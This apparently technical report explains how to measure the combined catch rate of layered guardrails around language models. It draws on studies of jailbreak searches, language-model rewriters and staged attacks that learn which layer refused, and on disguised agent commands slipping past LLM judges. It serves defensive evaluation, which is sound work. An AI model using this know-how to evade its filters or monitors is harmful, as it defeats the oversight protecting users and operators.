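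A multiplier of 1 means the mutation makes no difference to that layer. The multiplier can be below 1 if the mutation makes attacks easier for the layer to catch.

### The strongest layer has the most to lose

No layer can miss more than 100% of attacks, so the largest possible multiplier for a layer is 1/*m*. A layer that misses few attacks has more room to get worse:

| Layer that mutation disables | Its miss rate before | Multiplier | New *M* |
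|---|---|---|---|
| A (rules) | 40% | 2.5 | 2% |
| B (guard model) | 20% | 5 | 4% |
| C (LLM judge) | 10% | 10 | 8% |

Disabling the judge does more damage than doubling all three miss rates. Disabling the rules does much less.

Percentage-point changes in catch rate don't show this difference. In Maiorano's tests, paraphrasing cut the pattern rules' catch rate on jailbreaks from 20% to 5%, so the miss rate rose only from 80% to 95%, a multiplier of 1.2. A layer whose catch rate fell from 99% to 84% would also lose 15 points, but its miss rate would rise from 1% to 16%, a multiplier of 16.

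The formula needs adjusting if the layers' misses are correlated. With a miss correlation φ of 0.4, 6.8% of attacks get past both B and C. If mutation doubles both layers' miss rates and φ stays the same, 15.8% get past both, which is 2.3 times as many rather than the fourfold increase the formula gives. Despite the smaller multiplier, the correlated pair still misses about twice as many attacks after mutation as an independent pair, whose miss rate would rise from 2% to 8%.

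### When one mutation affects several layers

A mutation weakens several layers at once if it removes a feature they all rely on. It can also evade one layer but trigger another. For example, character-level changes can get past pattern rules but raise the text's perplexity, which a perplexity filter may detect.

Two layers that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested on Vicuna-7B show both effects. One is a likelihood filter and the other is the probe on the model's middle layer:

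| Form of the attack | Filter misses | Probe misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| With a fixed suffix | 0% | 78% | 0% |
| In fluent text | 100% | 96% | 96% |

The figures in the last column don't depend on the layers being independent, because the filter caught either every attack of a given form or none. The suffix made the probe miss seven times as many attacks, but the filter caught every attack with the suffix. Nearly all attacks written as fluent text got past both layers.

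For the running example, suppose that different mutations change the miss rates as follows:

| Mutation | A misses | B misses | C misses | *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% | 10% | 0.8% |
| Character-level | 80% | 20% | 5% | 0.8% |
| Wording | 80% | 40% | 10% | 3.2% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 80% | 50% | 30% | 12% |

Character-level mutation doubles A's miss rate but halves C's, because C is more likely to flag text with odd spelling, so *M* does not change. Rewriting raises all three miss rates and makes *M* 15 times as high.

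If the four rows are equally common, *M* averages 4.2%. Averaging each layer's miss rate first gives 70%, 32.5% and 13.75%, which multiply to only 3.1%. That figure is too low because rewriting makes all the layers worse on the same attacks, which correlates their misses just as hard attacks do. An operator should instead multiply the miss rates within each class of mutation and then average the results. Even 4.2% is too low for an attacker who has learned that rewriting works best, for whom *M* is 12%.

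To get past the whole stack, an attacker needs a single input that gets past every layer. If changes that help an input past one layer make another more likely to stop it, few such inputs may exist, and the stack could stop more attacks than separate tests of its layers suggest. Most of the layers that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested showed little sign of this conflict. Excluding the guard model, prompts from a search against one layer succeeded 71.7% of the time against that layer and 69.5% of the time against the others. Four of the seven layers hardly interfered with these prompts, so a search had almost nothing to adapt to. The guard model did interfere, and no more than 3% of the prompts from any search succeeded against it.

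### The guard model under two kinds of attack

That 3% held for only one kind of mutation. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their main tests with a genetic search, which recombines ready-made sentences around a harmful request and keeps the combinations that work best. They then repeated the tests with a language model that rewrites the prompt after reading the target's reply. These are the attack success rates on Vicuna-7B, with one layer in place at a time:

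| Layer | Genetic search | Language-model rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% |
| Altered copies | 65% | 19% |
| Refusal instruction | 75% | 7% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The rewriter tested about a thirtieth as many candidates as the genetic search, which probably explains why it did worse in every row except the guard model's. It did better against the guard model despite the smaller budget, and the result was consistent across three separate runs, at 22%, 17% and 19%. Of the 64 attempts that beat the guard model under either method, 55 succeeded only with the rewriter.

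Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the guard model recognises the genetic search's framing sentences as a jailbreak attempt, whereas the rewriter changes the request itself until it seems harmless. Dividing each attack's success rate against the guard model by its rate with no layer roughly estimates the share of otherwise successful attacks that the guard model let through. This share was about 4% for the genetic search and about 87% for the rewriter, or about 21 times as high, out of a possible maximum of 25.

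The refusal instruction showed the opposite pattern, making no difference to the genetic search but cutting the rewriter's success rate by two-thirds. An operator who tested with the genetic search would keep the guard model and drop the instruction, while one who tested with the rewriter might do the reverse. Using both layers could therefore be worthwhile, although the instruction also makes the model refuse many harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed report the rewriter's results only for single layers, so it isn't known how the two would perform together against it.

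### Disguised actions and pairs of judges

Yang's data on AI agents can be used to test whether disguising an action helps it get past two LLM judges at once. Yang marked actions as disguised based only on their text, not on any layer's verdict. A narrow definition covered commands in an encoded or indirect form, which made up 65 of the 560 dangerous actions. A broader definition added commands that execute other code or code from a remote source, bringing the total to 126.

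Yang compared the odds that two judges both missed a disguised action with the odds that they both missed a plain action of similar difficulty. A ratio above 1 would mean disguise makes shared misses more likely. The median ratio for the six pairs of judges was 0.00 under the narrow definition and 0.17 under the broad one. Eleven of the twelve ratios were below 1, but only two of the twelve were statistically significant.

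Disguised actions therefore got past both judges less often than plain ones did. Judges may treat the disguise as a warning sign, because people doing routine work rarely need to encode their commands.

The numbers behind this are very small. Under the narrow definition, no pair of judges shared more than three misses on disguised actions. If disguise made no difference, we would expect even Opus and Sonnet, the pair with the most shared misses, to share only about six. Yang also left the pattern rules out of the comparison, because they match much the same textual signs that the definitions of disguise use. So the data can't show whether judges tend to catch actions that evade the rules, which an operator combining A with C would want to know.

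Nobody had adjusted these disguises to get past a particular layer either. Yang warns that even if two layers together catch almost as many actions on a fixed list as multiplying their miss rates would predict, they may not protect against an attacker who aims at the actions both miss.

### How paraphrasing changed the coverage of four endpoints

Maiorano's June 2026 study tested which defence stops which kind of attack. It used four synthetic endpoints, small programs that stand in for AI applications. One had no defences. Another had only a refusal filter with eight pattern rules. A third had only budget controls, which limit the length of responses, the choice of model and the number of requests per second. The fourth, the full stack, had both the filter and the budget controls, required authentication to list the application's tools, and removed passwords and personal data from the text.

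An automated scanner first sent each endpoint 17 fixed probes and counted signs of vulnerability. Maiorano then measured how many of 60 attack templates, and of 300 paraphrases of them, each endpoint blocked when the requests arrived slowly:

| Endpoint | Signs of vulnerability, fixed probes | Original templates blocked | Paraphrases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defences | 40 | 0% | 0% |
| Refusal filter | 25 | 10% | 2% |
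| Budget controls | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| Full stack | 0 | 10% | 2% |

The full stack blocked one in ten attacks from the larger set of templates, and one in fifty after paraphrasing. It had looked complete on the fixed probes, where the filter removed every sign of jailbreaks and leaked instructions, and only the full stack protected the list of tools.

The full stack did no better than the filter alone because only the filter evaluated the requests in chat messages. The other defences act elsewhere, for instance by removing a password from a response. That can prevent harm without counting as a block, so the 2% understates the full stack's protection.

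Maiorano concludes that budget controls resist paraphrasing, but in this test they blocked nothing before or after it, so their catch rate could not fall. A better argument for the conclusion is that a limit on requests doesn't depend on what a prompt says. Its multiplier under a change of wording should therefore be 1, as should that of a permission check on a tool. These controls can't recognise a harmful question, but they can limit what an attacker gains after the text-reading layers have failed.

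The study is too small to give reliable rates, because the filter blocked only 6 of the original templates and 5 of the paraphrases. Maiorano checked only 15 paraphrases by hand to see whether they kept the original intent, and any that had become harmless would exaggerate the fall.

A fifth endpoint, with a real model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) behind the full stack's defences, had the same block rates as the filter. Maiorano takes this to mean the model's own safety training added nothing measurable on these attacks. But only a fixed refusal phrase or an error code counted as a block, so if Gemini refused in different words, the attack would have been counted as getting through.

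### What a refusal reveals

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) report in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* that a staged attack, which targets the layers one after another, succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 0% for conventional attacks. That result depended on the attacker learning which layer had blocked each failed attempt, so they recommend that refusals not reveal which layer produced them.

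In the running example, if every failure looks the same and each attempt is a fresh random try, an attacker needs 1/*M*, or 125, attempts on average to get past all three layers. If the attacker can see which layer blocked an attempt, and can keep whatever worked against one layer while turning to the next, the average falls to 1/0.4 + 1/0.2 + 1/0.1, or 17.5 attempts. Adding a fourth layer with a 10% miss rate would multiply the first average by ten, to 1,250, but would add only ten attempts to the second, bringing it to 27.5.

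The second calculation is a best case for the attacker, because a change that gets past one layer may undo the progress made against another. It is therefore useful to combine layers where evading one makes another harder to evade, even when the operator can't hide which layer blocked an input.

To hide which layer refused a request, McKenzie and colleagues advise giving every refusal the same format and response time. Even if the messages are identical, timing can reveal the layer, because an input filter can refuse before the model has written anything, while an output filter has to wait for a response. The operator therefore has to delay the early refusals. Hiding the layer is harder in a service that shows the answer as the model writes it, since an answer that stops partway points to the output filter. The protected model's own refusals also tend to differ from a filter's standard reply.

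When every layer returns the same refusal, ordinary users can't tell whether to reword a harmless question or give up. The operator can still privately log which layer blocked each request, to investigate complaints and tune thresholds.

Withholding this information would not be enough. McKenzie and colleagues developed the attack on one system and transferred it to another, which they treated as a black box, and it still succeeded 33% of the time. They also recommend against using publicly available models as production filters, because an attacker can study a public model without sending the operator any requests.

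Their percentages may not apply to commercial stacks. They built their own stack from open models, probably much smaller than commercial ones, and without the large sets of generated data used to train Anthropic's classifiers. But they allowed a false alarm rate of 15%, far higher than a real service could accept, which should have made the stack harder to beat.

### One strong layer or several weak ones

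*When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an operator might do better to put the whole budget into a single strong layer if an intelligent attacker can work through the layers one by one. Above some level of skill, an attacker can get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort. For example, no collection of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs would stop a state-backed hacker with an unpublished software flaw.

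In the formula, such an attacker raises every weak layer's multiplier to its maximum at the same time. If 2% of attacks come from people this capable, *M* can't fall below 2%, however many weak layers the operator adds.

OscarD also argues that complexity is itself a weakness. More layers can interact in more ways, which gives attackers more to exploit and makes the whole system harder for the operator to reason about.

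Another commenter replied that safety engineers add barriers because even a barrier that seems excellent can fail, and that they don't see the Swiss cheese model as a choice between many poor barriers and one good one. OscarD answered that budgets are limited, so money spent on one layer isn't available for another.

The two positions make different assumptions about what an attack does to the layers. Compare four independent layers that each catch 70% of attacks, one layer that catches 99%, and that strong layer backed up by one of the weak ones:

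| Situation | Four weak layers | One strong layer | One strong and one weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attacks | 0.8% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Mutation doubles every miss rate | 13% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Mutation disables the best layer | 2.7% | 100% | 30% |

On the original attacks, the four weak layers and the single strong one perform almost equally well. If mutation affects every layer, the four weak layers do much worse because the doubling compounds across all four. If mutation disables only one layer, an operator with a single layer has no protection left. Adding a weak layer to the strong one helps in all three situations, but the weak layer alone is still inadequate if mutation disables the strong one.

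The measurements by Alotaibi and Ahmed give some support to each side. Against the genetic search, six weaker layers together let 57% of attacks through and the guard model alone let through 3%, so one strong layer was clearly the better choice. But the rewriter got past the guard model six times as often as the genetic search had. An operator can't be sure that a layer is strong until it has been tested against mutations its builders did not anticipate.

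As OscarD acknowledges, a weak layer that fails to stop an attack can also delay the attacker or show that an attack is under way. If a new mutation makes the strong layer ineffective, repeated flags from a weak one can still help the operator identify the attacker's account.

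## How to measure an effective catch rate

The guard model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests did much better against one search method than against the other, so testing with only one method would have been misleading. The choice of attack is one of several things that can distort a measured catch rate. A five-step test controls for the main ones.

### The test in order

1. Fix the attack set and the mutation budget before testing. Otherwise the tester can drop awkward attacks, or stop as soon as the result looks good. The budget should count every candidate that a search tries, not just the prompt it settles on. The inputs also must not give away the answer. Yang hid the written descriptions of the actions from the judges, because 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a telltale word. When a DeepSeek judge could read the descriptions, its misses on the cloud-related actions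 fell from 7 to 0 under the strict count.

2. Run the attacks on the model with no layers. This *undefended control* stops the layers from getting credit for attacks that would have failed anyway. It should include several runs, because a search gives different results each time. After two runs on Llama-2-7b-chat, no pair of layers was more strongly correlated than the control. A third run lowered the control's average correlation from 0.504 to 0.304, and eight of the 21 pairs were then above it.

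3. Score every layer on the same inputs, under the conditions of the live service. If the layers receive different attacks, nobody can count the misses they share. Small changes in conditions also matter. Claude judges changed between 10% and 16% of their verdicts when Yang sent actions one at a time instead of in batches of ten. The tester should also record which model answers each call. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches, and in 36 of them the only sign was the model name logged with each call. The older model judged 79% of the dangerous actions in one collection and 32% in another, so comparing the two collections would partly have meant comparing two models.

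4. Attack the assembled stack. Tests of single layers can't show how the layers interact, or whether a search can find one input that gets past them all. The control needs the same search budget as the stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed started their searches against each layer from prompts that an earlier search of the unprotected model had produced, so those searches had a head start. On Llama-2, the attack success rate was 50% with the altered-copies safeguard and 15% with no layers, mostly because the longer search had found stronger prompts.

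5. Run harmless traffic through the assembled stack with the same thresholds. Without this step, a stack that blocks everything looks perfect. The operator should set the thresholds on separate data, since thresholds tuned to the test prompts make the false alarm rate look too low.

### How many attacks a test needs

A stack that catches every attack in a test may still have a joint miss rate *M* above zero. If the attacks are independent, the chance of catching all *n* of them is (1 − *M*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *M* that makes this chance 5%:

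(1 − *M*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *M* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. A result of no misses in 300 attacks is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to 1%. The stack in the running example, with an *M* of 0.8%, would get through a 300-attack test without a miss about 9% of the time.

To show that *M* is below 0.1%, an operator needs 3,000 attacks without a miss. The same rule applies to false alarms, so showing a rate below 0.05% takes 6,000 harmless requests without a false alarm. The bound rises to about 4.7/*n* with one miss and about 6.3/*n* with two.

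Comparing two stacks takes more data. Suppose one misses 0.8% of attacks and the other 1.6%. A test needs about 2,900 independent attacks on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Matching attempts can make a comparison more sensitive, because only pairs with different outcomes matter. Alotaibi and Ahmed matched Vicuna-7B attempts with and without the altered-copies safeguard by request and run. The attack succeeded only without the safeguard in 43 pairs and only with it in 15. If the safeguard made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in 10,000.

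### Mutants of one seed are not independent

These calculations overstate the evidence if many of the attacks are mutants of the same seed. If a layer catches one mutant, it will probably catch others like it. With *k* mutants per seed and a correlation of ρ (rho) between the outcomes for mutants of the same seed:

effective number of tests = total number of tests / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)

For 100 seeds with 50 mutants each and a ρ of 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. The 5,000 mutants are therefore worth only about 318 independent tests. Using more seeds and fewer mutants of each gives much more information for the same total:

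| Seeds | Mutants per seed | Equivalent independent tests | Upper bound on *M* if none get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 318 | 0.94% |
| 500 | 10 | 1,351 | 0.22% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 2,273 | 0.13% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.06% |

With 100 seeds and a ρ of 0.3, even an unlimited number of mutants would be worth no more than 333 tests.

A tester can't estimate ρ from a test with no misses, because every outcome is the same. The cautious choice is to count only the seeds. With 100 seeds, this gives an upper bound of 3% on the miss rate.

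Repeated searches for the same harmful request cause a similar problem. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Vicuna-7B, the correlation between runs on the same request ranged from 0.42 to 0.65, depending on the layer. With no layers it was 0.62, so their 300 attempts (three runs on each of 100 requests) give about as much information as 134 independent ones. Their 95% interval for the attack success rate without layers, 69% to 79%, treats all 300 as independent. An interval for harmful requests in general, not just these 100, should be about 67% to 81%.

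The same caution applies to Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven-layer stack on Llama-2, where none of 300 attempts succeeded. The upper bound on the success rate is 1% if the attempts are independent, but 3% if the three runs on each request always have the same outcome. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that they found no successful attack within the search budget, not that the success rate is zero.

### The chance of an unseen kind of miss

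An operator may also want to know whether more testing would reveal new kinds of miss. Ecologists face a similar question when they have sampled the insects in a forest and want to know how likely the next one is to belong to a species they haven't seen. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied their methods to fuzzing. The main one is the Good-Turing estimate:

chance that the next test reveals an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of tests

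If many kinds of miss appear only once in a test, there are probably others just as rare that haven't appeared yet. Suppose 60 of 2,000 random mutants get past a guardrail stack, and these misses fall into 12 kinds, four of which appear only once. The chance that the next mutant reveals a new kind of miss is about 4/2,000, or 0.2%.

Böhme's example is a fuzzer testing an image-processing library, where each kind of input takes a different path through the code. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs and had taken 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would be a new kind was 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was 0.8 in a million, and no input had crashed the program. Böhme classified a crashing input as a different kind from any normal one, so the first crash would be a new kind. The estimate is therefore also an upper bound on the chance that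 the next input causes a crash. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives the same interpretation for any run that has found no errors.

To use this bound on a stack with no misses so far, the tester has to classify the blocked mutants too, for instance by mutation type and by which layers flagged them. If the tester classified only the misses, the estimate would be zero however short the test, because no kind would have appeared once.

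The estimate can be far too high when one test reveals several new kinds. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2025) describes an imaginary program whose first run covers 23 new blocks of code, so the formula gives an impossible probability of 23/1. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one kind seen only once. On eight real programs, this reduced the typical error to a fifth.

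Adaptive search is a more serious problem for guardrails. Both the Good-Turing estimate and the 3/*n* rule assume that every test is a random draw from the same distribution, but an adaptive fuzzer changes the distribution as it learns. Suppose a fuzzer makes 1,900 mutants from ordinary seeds, then finds a promising seed and makes 100 mutants from that. Eight kinds of miss appear only once, two in the first 1,900 mutants and six in the last 100. For the whole run, the estimated chance that the next mutant reveals a new kind of miss is 8/2,000, or 0.4%. But the fuzzer is now working from the promising seed, where the chance is closer to 6/100, or 6%.

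*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk under adaptive search, although Böhme's early experiments had suggested that they worked reasonably well there. It also found that an engineer who relied on them might stop testing far too soon. An operator should therefore calculate these bounds only from randomly chosen mutants, and report an adaptive search separately, with its budget and the number of successes. Even for random mutants, the bounds cover only inputs that the fuzzer can produce, and an attacker may use others.

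### Scoring verdicts that ask for a person

The OpenAI judge in Yang's study answered "review" for 47 dangerous actions, while the other layers did so for between 2 and 17. These are the five conclusions that depend on how such verdicts count:

| Result | Review counts as caught | Review counts as missed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI judge's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its φ with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
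| Tests significantly favouring rules and a judge over two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Extra actions caught when it joins three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers in its pairs | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

Yang describes all five as reversals, although the last two are better described as reductions. In every case, the OpenAI judge looks better when review counts as a catch. It drops from the most accurate judge to an ordinary one when review counts as a miss.

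Yang recommends reporting both versions. An operator with human reviewers can also measure how often they stop a dangerous action in time. If reviewers stopped 60% of the 47 actions in time, the judge's miss rate would be about 4.8%. The same approach should apply to harmless requests, since waiting for a review inconveniences the user even if the reviewer eventually approves the request.

### Errors by the grader

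Measuring attack success also requires judging whether each response is harmful, and researchers usually use another language model for this. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent their grader the same material twice in 6,474 cases. In 4.7% of them, the grader gave different verdicts on whether the attack had succeeded, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

Grading errors matter most when few attacks succeed. Suppose a grader correctly marks 90% of harmful responses as harmful, but also marks 2% of harmless ones as harmful. If the true attack success rate is 74%, the measured rate is 67%. If the true rate is 0.8%, the measured rate is 2.7%, more than three times the true rate, and most of the responses marked harmful are actually harmless.

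Alotaibi and Ahmed had the grader judge each response five times and took the majority verdict. This reduces random errors but can't correct a consistent bias. One of them labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts and counted 494 successful attacks, compared with 402 in the automated labels. When the grader's five votes were split, the human label matched the majority verdict only 56% of the time. The sample deliberately included the hardest cases, so these figures overstate the grader's overall error rate. Using the human labels where available raised the attack success rates by up to 6 percentage points.

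The grader also refused to judge 240 of the 8,003 responses. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent these to a grader from another developer, which judged 167 of them to be successful attacks. Counting the refusals as failed attacks instead would have lowered the success rates under the genetic search by 7 to 9 points for every layer except the guard model.

### When blocking makes no difference

The undefended control is most informative when it uses exactly the same prompts as the layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results for 800 shared attack prompts on Vicuna-7B show how little most of the layers did:

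| Layer | Prompts blocked | Unprotected model's response returned | Attack success rate | Correlation with no layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 800 | 73.5% | – |
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 800 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 800 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
| Anomaly filter | 7 | 793 | 72.8% | 0.981 |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 770 | 71.1% | 0.942 |
| Refusal instruction | 0 | 3 | 71.3% | 0.645 |
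| Altered copies | 0 | 0 | 57.0% | 0.440 |
| Guard model | 786 | 14 | 1.4% | 0.071 |

The last column compares which prompts succeed with the layer and without it. A correlation of 1 means the same prompts succeed either way. Four of the seven layers each left the unprotected model's response unchanged on at least 770 of the 800 prompts. The refusal instruction changed nearly every response but barely lowered the success rate, so a change in output isn't evidence of protection.

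A layer can also block many prompts while preventing little harm. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 attacks would succeed with no layers in place. One layer on its own blocks 640 attacks (64%), all of which would have failed anyway, so 150 still succeed. Another layer on its own blocks only 120 (12%), but all of those would have succeeded, so only 30 attacks still do.

On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked more of the shared prompts than the anomaly filter did, but its correlation with no layers was 0.965, compared with 0.520 for the filter.

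A better measure is the share of otherwise successful attacks that a layer prevents:

share prevented = 1 − (success rate with the layer / success rate without it)

On the shared prompts for Vicuna-7B, the effective catch rate is 98% for the guard model, 22% for the altered copies and 3% for the middle-layer probe. These rates are net of any attacks that would have failed without the safeguard but succeeded because it changed the model's response.

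### What a reported catch rate must name

A catch rate is useful to another operator only if the report names five things:

- The stack, including the order and thresholds of its layers. If one layer changes the prompt, moving it changes what later layers read.
- The attacker, including the mutations used and what the attacker knows about the layers.
- The target model and its exact version, since a probe reads that model's activations and attack success depends on its refusals.
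- The number of attempts, both per request and in total, with the number of separate seeds.
- The false alarm rate of the assembled stack, and the harmless requests used to measure it.

For Alotaibi and Ahmed's main stack, a short report could read: "Seven layers around Vicuna-7B, in the published order and at the published thresholds, were tested against a genetic search that used knowledge of the defence and typically tried 720 candidates per request. The attack succeeded in 2% of 300 attempts (three on each of 100 requests), compared with 74% without the layers. The stack refused 83% of 100 matched harmless prompts, compared with 8% for the model alone."
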